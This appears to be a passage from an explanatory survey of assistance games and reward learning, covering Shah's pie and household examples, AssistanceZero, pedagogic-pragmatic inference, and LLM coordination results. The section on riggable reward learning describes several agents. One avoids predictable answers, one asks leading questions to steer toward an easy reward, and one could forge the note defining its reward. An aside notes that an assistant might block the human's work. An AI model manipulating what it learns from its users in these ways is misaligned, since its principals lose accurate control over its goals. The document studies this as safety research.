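On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described the first design, which he calls *reward learning*, as a system with two modules, one that works out what the human wants and one that acts on the result. In the alternative, *assistance*, a single module does both jobs, as in an assistance game. It learns about the reward parameter $\theta$ only where that should help it earn more reward later.

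The distinction is about how the robot reasons once it is running, not how its designers train it. They could train either kind of robot with human feedback, such as comparisons between two videos of behaviour.

In *active* reward learning, the robot can choose its questions. Suppose it gets $k$ of them. A solution then has two parts: a rule that picks each question in light of the earlier answers, and a function $f$ that takes the complete list of questions $q_i$ and answers $y_i$ and returns a policy for acting. The best solution maximises

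$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,y}\Big[V_\theta\big(f(q_1,y_1,\dots,q_k,y_k)\big)\Big],$$

where $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if $\theta$ is the true parameter. An assistance problem is an assistance game with the human's policy held fixed. Its solution is a single robot policy, which looks at everything that has happened so far and picks the next action, whether that is a question or a physical movement.

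Shah and colleagues showed that active reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions. The game must be communicative, meaning that the human's actions inform the robot without changing the world. It must also have two phases. For the first $k$ rounds the robot only asks and the human only answers, and after that the robot only acts and the human does nothing.

Any reward learner can be turned into a policy for the restricted game that asks whatever the questioning rule picks for $k$ rounds, then follows the policy that $f$ returns. Conversely, any policy for the restricted game can be split at round $k$ into a questioning rule and a later part that depends on the answers, which is $f$. The human answers the same way in both problems and the questions don't change the world, so the physical work starts from the same place and earns the same rewards. The $k$ rounds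 of questions delay those rewards, but this discounts them by the same factor for every policy and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The best solution to one problem is therefore the best solution to the other.

Lifting the restrictions only adds policies, so it can never lower the best achievable reward. Whether it raises it depends on the task.

### Baking before asking

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and would probably guess wrong. But the crust is the same for all three. The sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to get home, ask her which filling she wants, and finish the pie.

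A reward learner cannot express this plan, because its function $f$ produces a policy only after the last answer has come in, so every physical action has to follow every question. The planner inside $f$ may have the information that the crust suits all three pies, but it can't use it to have the robot make the crust before asking about the filling, because planning starts only after the robot has the answer.

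We can illustrate the lost reward with invented numbers. Suppose Alice gets home in three hours, the crust takes two hours, and filling and baking take one more. Each of the three fillings is equally likely to be the right one. The right pie earns a reward of 1 when it is ready and Alice is home, and the wrong one earns nothing. Each hour of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

| Plan | Right pie ready after | Expected reward |
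|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and never ask | 3 hours, with probability 1/3 | 0.24 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then bake | 6 hours | 0.53 |
| Bake a guess, ask, start again if it was wrong | 3 or 6 hours | 0.60 |
| Make the crust, ask, then finish | 4 hours | 0.66 |

The third plan is what a robot might do if it alternated between acting with one module and learning with the other. Shah and colleagues call this *interactive reward learning*, and they included it to show why this commonly suggested fix fails. The modules still do not communicate. While the acting module is running, it plans as if the robot will never learn anything more, so it picks a filling and bakes the whole pie instead of stopping at the crust. In this example, that is better than waiting idly, but it wastes two pies out of three.

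The crust is valuable because it keeps the robot's options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* states this idea precisely for a robot that learns nothing until the human reveals the whole reward. One of its examples is a restaurant that prepares for a range of likely orders before customers sit down. Theorem 2.7 splits the value of any policy into the average reward the robot earns before the revelation and its ability, at that moment, to do well under whichever reward turns out to be true.

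If the revelation comes with the same probability $p$ in every round, the robot doesn't even need to solve a POMDP. It can solve an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[R(s;\theta)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V^*_\theta(s)\big]$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the most the robot could earn from state $s$ if it knew $\theta$. When Alice walks in, an unfilled crust is one hour away from any of the three pies, so its average $V^*$ is 0.9. A finished apple pie is worth 1 if she wants apple, but otherwise the robot needs another three hours, which makes it worth 0.73. Its average is 0.82, so the robot should leave the crust unfilled.

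This simplification depends on the human revealing everything at once, at a time the robot can't influence. A robot that chooses its own questions has to solve the full POMDP. According to the paper, it may also be unwise to let a robot maximise its own options, since it could wander too far away for anyone to reach and correct it.

### Questions that can wait, and answers nobody has to give

Shah's second example is a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's entire reward function before doing any work. It first asks what time she likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions are relevant to $\theta$. A person would not ask the last one, because the situation will probably never come up, but the robot can determine that only if the part of it that asks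 questions has access to the part that plans.

A reward learner that scores questions by value of information would also skip asking about the Martians, since the expected benefit is tiny. But it can't postpone a question until it finds out whether the answer matters. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the owner will have guests tonight. If they come, knowing which cups she wants for them adds 0.6 to the reward, while asking reduces the reward by 0.02. At the start of the day, the answer has an expected value of only 0.018, less than the 0.02 lost by asking, so the reward learner is right not to ask and has to guess if guests turn up. A robot that can ask at any time asks only if guests arrive, gaining 0.58 on those evenings and about 0.017 on average over all evenings.

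Ellis and colleagues also wanted robots to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, but their method requires the designer to specify which differences count. In an assistance game, the robot's planning determines which differences count. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) makes the same argument for an assistant that gives advice instead of taking over decisions. Because the assistant learns while it helps, it can reduce its uncertainty about both a person's biases and her reward where this matters for its next decision.

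The robot can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's third example, it starts by loading dirty dishes into the dishwasher, which the human almost certainly wants. Meanwhile, it sees the human collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard form of reward learning from behaviour, usually assumes that a person first demonstrates the whole task, often by steering the robot by remote control, and that the robot does the task alone later. A robot that learned this way could help with the next pie but not the current one.

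These arguments are all about the best possible policy. Shah says in the interview that the paper's aim was to check whether optimal behaviour in an assistance game is what people would want, leaving aside how to compute that behaviour.

### What trained assistants have learned to do

Researchers have shown in very small worlds that such behaviour can emerge from training, without anyone programming it. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents to collect objects on a grid. One agent, the principal, knew which of two kinds of object to collect. The other, the assistant, did not, and the two could communicate only by moving around. Both agents gained a point for each object of the right kind and lost a point for each wrong one. Both learned by trial and error, and the assistant's network had a memory that lasted through each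 game.

When the principal lost points for moving, the pair averaged 3.6 points per game, compared with 1.2 for a principal working alone and 4.0 for a pair in which the assistant also knew the target. The assistant had learned to watch the principal's first moves, or notice that it was staying put, and then do nearly all of the collecting. In another experiment, each agent could see only the neighbouring squares. The assistant walked alongside the principal until a move revealed the target, then went off to collect by itself. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) reports similar results. A trained helper cut the informed agent's actions from 29 to about 4 per game and raised the reward from 5.99 to 9.29 out of 10.

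Woodward and colleagues then designed a game in which asking would be useful. In half of the games the assistant could see for itself whether an object was worth collecting, so a principal that always volunteered the information would often waste a move. In the trained pairs, an assistant that didn't know stepped into the principal's view. The principal moved until it could see the object, then took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. This can fairly be called a question and an answer, because the assistant moved into view only when it lacked the information. But the game had only eight possible set-ups, and the researchers used the same eight for training and testing.

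Ten people then took the principal's place in a larger game, each playing 20 rounds with a trained assistant and 20 without. They scored significantly higher with the assistant (4.2) than alone (3.8), but pairs of trained agents scored 4.6. Almost all of the remaining gap came from the 12% of games in which the assistant misread the person and collected only the wrong fruit. The assistants had learned the habits of one particular partner, which people did not always share.

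Laidlaw and colleagues studied a far larger problem with AssistanceZero, their Minecraft building assistant. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The human and the assistant share a reward, gaining a point for each block placement or removal that brings the structure closer to the plan and losing a point for each that takes it further away. As with the pie, the assistant can do some of the work while knowing little about the goal. For example, it can help dig a foundation long before it could guess the decorations.

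Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO easily learned to build a house from a known plan, but when the plan was hidden, the basic version learned to build almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to early training, when nearly every block the assistant touches is a mistake, so it learns to leave the blocks alone. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they note that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant trained this way might have a reason to stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

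AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action, although both happen in every round. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. It works as follows:

1. The network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs: a probability for each action the assistant could take, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block at every position in the finished house, and a probability for each of the human's possible next actions.
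2. To choose a move, the assistant simulates many futures. In each one it tries actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and draws the human's responses from the network's predictions.
3. It scores each simulated step by averaging the reward over the houses the network considers possible. When it reaches a new situation, it runs the network again and uses the estimate of future reward to update the value of the moves that led there.
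4. After a batch of games, training adjusts all four outputs. The action probabilities move towards the choices the search made, the reward estimate towards the reward the pair earned, and the two sets of predictions towards the real plan and the human's real moves.

Step 3 lets the assistant make plans that use information it hasn't received yet, which a reward learner cannot do. Each point in the search represents a complete history, including simulated human moves, so the house predicted at that point reflects what the assistant would have learned by then.

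The assistant also needed simulated humans to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions. Simulated humans that only maximised reward predicted the recorded moves badly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted the moves well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a hybrid that searches for moves that are both rewarding and humanlike. It finished 91% of a house in 20 minutes, close to the 95% that people finished.

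With this simulated human, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models. The first learned to predict human building moves from 10,000 simulated games and acted when it was confident of the next move, like software that autocompletes code. The second started from the same network and then learned to imitate the experienced player.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human's building actions | House completed |
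|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

Real people then built the same house several times, with a different helper each time. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built the walls one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

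The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the imitation method, which had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The researchers also didn't test the full method behind most chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. More importantly, the assistant can't ask questions; it can only move, place a block, break a block or wait. Its success is good evidence that an assistant can learn from a person's behaviour during a shared task, even with an enormous number of possible goals, but the evidence for learned questions still comes from much smaller games. The assistant can't ask questions in the repeated game for which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved guarantees in 2026 either. It only responds to the human's action in each round.

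In their 2025 paper, Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but don't test, a way for a language model to learn to ask questions. The messages in a chat would be the actions, and a written description of a task, hidden from the assistant, would be the reward parameter. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description at the end and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically rewards a single reply, which discourages clarifying questions because a question leaves the task unfinished. An assistant that is rewarded at the end of the conversation would have a reason to ask, especially if the user can't explain the task in one or two messages.

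### Could the robot fish for convenient answers?

A robot that plans its own questions has some control over which reward it learns. Some rewards are easier to earn than others, so the robot might ask the questions most likely to lead it to an easy one. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens.

In the running example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the word of whichever parent they ask first. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", then choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career, so the child asks the mother. They would ask her even if doing so carried a penalty of 1 under both rewards, because 9 is still more than 1. With that penalty, though, asking the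 mother is worse than asking the father under either reward on its own.

Formally, a learning process assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after each complete history $h$, and the agent tries to score highly on whatever reward it ends up with. The process is *unriggable* if the expected result of learning,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, from any point in the history. Otherwise it is *riggable*. A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the true reward depends only on facts about the environment and the agent's actions merely help it find out what those facts are.

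Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopted the answer of the first parent it met, with an agent whose learning process was uninfluenceable.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | True reward | Uninfluenceable agent |
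|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The agent can predict exactly what its parents would say, and it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to a less rewarding career. The third row shows that an unriggable process can still go wrong. On average, asking the father leads to the same mix of careers as asking the mother, but his answers aren't the ones that count. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a chess player whose side and goal depend on a coin flip, and who can reverse the goal before the flip. The player should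 reverse it, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Both goals remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the player then tries to lose every game.

An ideal robot in an assistance game avoids these problems. Its reward depends on the true $\theta$, which was fixed before the game began, and its answers are only evidence about $\theta$. Suppose it asks question $x$ and hears answer $y$. By Bayes' rule,

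$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,P(\theta \mid x, y) \;=\; \sum_y P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta) \;=\; P(\theta).$$

The robot's belief before asking a question equals the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. Suppose the kitchen robot gives tea a probability of 0.6 and asks a question its owner answers correctly 90% of the time. It expects to hear "tea" with probability 0.58, which would raise its belief in tea to 0.93, and "coffee" with probability 0.42, which would lower it to 0.14. The average is still 0.6. The robot therefore can't choose a question that it expects, on average, to raise its belief in coffee, however much easier coffee is to make.

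This robot also has no reason to avoid an answer it can predict. If it were certain that its owner would say "tea", and that she says so only when she wants tea, it would already believe she wants tea. If the mother in the career example says "banker" whatever is best for her child, a robot with a correct human model learns nothing from asking. Armstrong and colleagues' own results support this reply, because they prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Bayesian learning about a fixed fact is uninfluenceable.

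The reply holds only if the robot uses the same human model to predict answers and to interpret them. Suppose its designers give it an update rule that treats every answer as 90% reliable, but the robot learns from experience that when it asks "You'd like coffee, wouldn't you?", its owner says yes 95% of the time, whatever she wants. Before asking, it gives coffee a probability of 0.4. It can predict that asking this leading question will raise that probability to about 0.82 on average. If coffee is easier to make and the robot plans to maximise whatever reward it will later believe in, it should ask the leading question. Armstrong and colleagues cite a similar case, in which an algorithm that benefits when a user enters the right password has an incentive to reveal the password while asking for it.

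Trained systems may not meet the condition exactly. AssistanceZero predicts the human's moves and the goal with separate outputs of one network, and these predictions are consistent only as far as training on the same games makes them so. Training offers some protection because it scores the assistant against the real plan. An assistant that shifted its own prediction toward a simpler house would lose a point for every wrong block. This protection requires the designers to know the true goal during training, as they do in a simulation.

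Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward in terms of what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If its instructions refer instead to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note. However, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, Armstrong and colleagues expect it to be riggable almost always. The Bayesian reply has a similar limit. It assumes $\theta$ is fixed, so it gives no protection when the robot can change what the person wants.

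## How should the human answer, and how should the robot read the answer?

So far, most of the robots have assumed that the human answers or acts according to a fixed formula. But in an assistance game, the shared reward gives her a reason to choose her actions partly to inform the robot. A robot that expects to be taught should draw different conclusions from her actions than a robot that assumes she is acting alone.

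### When it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a small game in which a human and then a robot each act once. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

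If the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. She has a reason to make one of each only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it will make 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

Now suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot's 100 items are worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

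Making one of each gives a total of 51 whatever the value of $\theta$, while making two staples gives $92(1-\theta)$. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). The robot's best response stays the same when it learns that she does this, because its average estimate of $\theta$ after seeing one of each is still 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this pair of policies is optimal. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because most values fall outside the range where teaching helps.

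They also simulated a larger problem, in which a human steers a robot around a grid while it learns, and the robot then acts alone from a random starting square. The reward of each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a point of the map. An "expert" demonstration collected as much reward as possible. An "instructive" one gave up some reward so that the features along the path matched what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true $\theta$.

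In one example with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anything else. The instructive demonstration visited both areas. Across 500 random reward parameters, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, both with 3 features and with 10. The human in these tests was a program that knew the robot's learning algorithm, so the results show how much good teaching could help, but not whether people would teach this way.

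A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. The instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. If it assumes she moves at random, it learns nothing from her path. If it assumes she never makes a mistake, it expects only the best path for each reward. Many rewards share the same best path, so she can't show the robot which of them she has in mind.

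### Teaching, and expecting to be taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the reasoning with a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and the two routes are equally good. Suppose it starts with a belief of one half that the grass is allowed. The players can then reason at four levels:

1. A *literal human* acts as if she were alone. If the grass is allowed, she takes either route with equal probability. Otherwise she takes the pavement.
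2. A *literal robot* assumes that the human is literal. When it sees her take the pavement, its belief that the grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3.
3. A *pedagogic human* anticipates what the literal robot will infer. If the grass is allowed, she always walks on it, because that settles the matter.
4. A *pragmatic robot* assumes that the human is pedagogic. When it sees her take the pavement, it concludes that the grass is forbidden, since she would otherwise have walked on it.

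People seem to behave differently when someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) modelled a teacher who picks a demonstration $j$ of a reward $R$ with probability proportional to $P(R \mid j)^\alpha$. $P(R \mid j)$ is the probability an observer would assign to $R$ after seeing someone simply do the task that way, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. People taught simple goals in one experiment and more complex rewards in another, and their behaviour matched the model's qualitative predictions in both.

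The levels could go on forever, with a human who teaches a pragmatic robot, a robot that expects this, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) avoids this regress by looking for a *fixed point*, a way of acting and a way of interpreting that are each correct given the other. The human is Boltzmann-rational, but she values an action partly for the help she expects from the robot after it interprets that action, so she teaches only as much as helps the task. The robot uses the resulting action probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward.

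In their cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. She does nothing for a turn. A literal robot does not infer from this that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup. She behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets her.

With four possible recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal pair. At $\beta = 1$, the human makes so many mistakes that subtle signals in her actions are of little use, and the figures were 29% and 24%.

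### Computing both policies together

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that cut the time to solve a small cooking game from minutes to a fraction of a second. A *Bellman update*, the standard step in planning, computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that could follow it. The paper's version works backwards from the end of the game and considers complete plans for the robot. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^R$ to take now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action $a^H$ the human might take.

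Once a plan is fixed, the human's best action is easy to find, because she knows $\theta$ and the algorithm knows how the robot will respond to each thing she does. In the cooking game, where the reward depends on the state, the value of the plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

The maximum picks her best action separately for each $\theta$, so there is no need to search over her possible rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting robot policy is still optimal. With three ingredients, their method took five seconds, while the ordinary exact method had not finished after two hours.

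The update is "generalized" because it can replace the maximum with an average. If the human is Boltzmann-rational, the algorithm weights each of her actions by its probability under the Boltzmann formula. Other models of human error also work, as long as their probabilities depend on the values of her actions.

The solutions contained signals that nobody had programmed. In one game, a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Each player can prepare one portion per round, and the robot starts with the meat. A literal human who wants a sandwich might prepare meat or bread, but both also go into soup, so the robot remains unsure which dish she wants. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a round if she were cooking alone, but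 here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues then varied how the human behaved and what the robot had assumed about her, in a game with four recipes. When she taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not. A pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people teach a robot they are working with, but Malik and colleagues call it "very preliminary".

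### A ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

It might seem that a literal robot would eventually understand any human who was rational enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is false for a single action. Suppose that $k$ actions are equally good for the human's true goal, and that all of them are among the $m$ actions that are equally good for some other goal. If $b$ is the robot's initial belief in the true goal, then after seeing one of the shared actions its belief can rise to at most

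$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

More rationality does not help, since a perfectly rational person with the other goal might have done the same thing.

In the block-building example, the human and robot have already stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. A squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the human wants the squat shape, her only sensible move is to place a block at the side, so $k = 1$. If she wants the tall shape, either move works, so $m = 2$. After she places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the squat shape can therefore be at most $2b/(1+b)$.

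If $b$ is below 1/3, the robot's belief that the human wants the squat shape stays below one half even after she places a block at the side. Take $b = 0.25$. If she places her block at the side, the belief rises to only 0.40, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block. She therefore cannot get the squat shape with either move.

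A pragmatic robot gives her a way. For example, a pedagogic human might expect a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes because it chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. After a side placement, this robot is unsure of the shape and places its own block at the side 40% of the time. After a top placement, it is certain the shape is tall and wrongly places its own block on top only 12% of the time.

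| Her goal | Expected points, block at the side | Expected points, block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Squat shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

She now prefers one move under each goal, even though both moves were equally good for the tall shape when she ignored the robot. If she always follows these preferences, she chooses a side placement for the squat shape and a top placement for the tall one. A pragmatic robot that sees a side placement then becomes certain of the squat shape, whatever its initial belief, unless it had completely ruled that shape out.

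The signal is weaker when she is less reliable. If her own $\beta$ is 5, the pragmatic robot's belief in the squat shape rises from 0.25 to about 0.86. If her $\beta$ is 1, the belief reaches only about 0.40, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. The derivation also assumes that the imagined literal robot makes some mistakes. If it never did, both moves would always lead to the tall shape, and she would have no reason to prefer either. As that robot's error rate shrinks, her choices must become exponentially more precise to convey the same information.

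Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to solve a game exactly if two conditions hold. First, each goal must have its own signals, so that no action is a pedagogic human's best choice under two different goals. Second, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward while signalling as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. No policies can earn more than those of a fully informed pair, so policies that earn the same amount must be optimal. An algorithm can check both conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

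The block game meets both conditions. The paperclip game meets neither, because $\theta$ can take infinitely many values but the human has only three actions, and making one of each usually reduces her reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work games in which a signal narrows down the goal without fully identifying it. They tested their method only in simulation.

### What if she isn't teaching?

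Pragmatic interpretation works well when the human really is teaching. A designer may not know whether she is, and Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer. Let $U(H,R)$ be the reward a human and a robot earn together. They proved that in any game where both players receive the same payoff,

$$U(H_{\text{ped}},R_{\text{prag}}) \ge U(H_{\text{ped}},R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{prag}}).$$

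The proof has one step for each inequality. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with her. The pedagogic human chooses her answers to do well with a literal robot, so she does at least as well with one as the literal human does. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with her. So a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human.

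We can check this on the blocks. Suppose that a quarter of people want the squat shape, that the robot knows this, and that nobody makes mistakes. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worst with literal humans because half of those who want the tall shape happen to place their block at the side, and the robot reads this as a request for the squat shape.

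Milli and Dragan also tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person crossed a grid of tiles in three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, and people lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile. Some were told only to score points. Others also earned the points a learner scored after watching them, and they tended to cross more of the safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. The robot had to work out which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct.

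As predicted, a pragmatic robot paired with people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than a literal robot paired with people who were. With people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers evidently departed from the model in ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one.

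One departure is that people mix styles. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so most of the reversal remains unexplained.

Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help. Milli and Dragan explain that this can happen because a model predicts well if it gives high probability to what people do, whereas a robot's inference depends on how that probability differs between rewards. They construct a small data set in which one model makes the observed actions four times as likely as another does, yet applying Bayes' rule with it gives the true rewards a lower probability (0.125 against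 0.148, after correcting an error in the printed exponent).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, and so gives her more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In the block example, the literal robot is right 75% of the time only because it builds the tall shape for everyone, and people who want the squat shape can do nothing to get it. With the pragmatic robot, anyone can get the shape they want once they know what the two placements mean, but people who don't know may get the wrong one by accident. The literal robot is therefore safer for people who will use it once and never think about how it interprets them. The case for the pragmatic robot is stronger when people use it repeatedly and can see the results of their actions.

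### Two sensible codes can clash

A human who is teaching and a robot that expects to be taught can still misunderstand each other, like the owner and robot who read the mug's handle differently. Fisac and colleagues point out that the pair's reasoning can have several fixed points. Pressing a blue button could mean a request for a blue object or a red one, and the pair earns the full reward with either code if both players use it. They need a *convention*, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, describes as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem. People often settle on whichever option stands out, known as a *focal point*. In the block game, one code stands out because a human acting on her own who wants the squat shape has only one sensible move, placing a block at the side.

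A focal point helps only if both players see the same one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with pairs of language models that had made no agreement beforehand. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns both of them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall that blocks Bob's view of the animal. Two strangers who each pick a code for the light at random will average 0, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

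Most of the models used the light anyway, though two smaller ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. Telling the models that they were playing with a copy of themselves made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, although it had no consistent code to share with its copy. When Hayler and colleagues gave both players the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, pairs of different models consistently took the guaranteed 5 points.

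Newer systems are much better at coordinating with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to play cooperative games and revised them after test games in which each program played with itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, players trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 172 with their training partners and 36 with players from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. The coding agents had the best scores with unfamiliar partners on all six layouts, including some where the players had to form a convention during the game.

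Chirra and colleagues also gave the agents a written description of the conventions that people use in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints. These agents played better with a bot that follows the conventions than agents trained with earlier methods for playing with strangers. The partners in all these tests were programs, some of them trained on records of human games, so we don't yet know how well the agents would coordinate with people. The result suggests that a household robot and its user could agree in words on what a signal means before relying on it.

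### Learning a code through repeated play

Players who can't talk beforehand may still be able to build a code by playing many times. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success in their repeated game by *assistance regret*. If $\theta^{(t)}$ is the human's preference in round $t$, this compares what the players earn over $T$ rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

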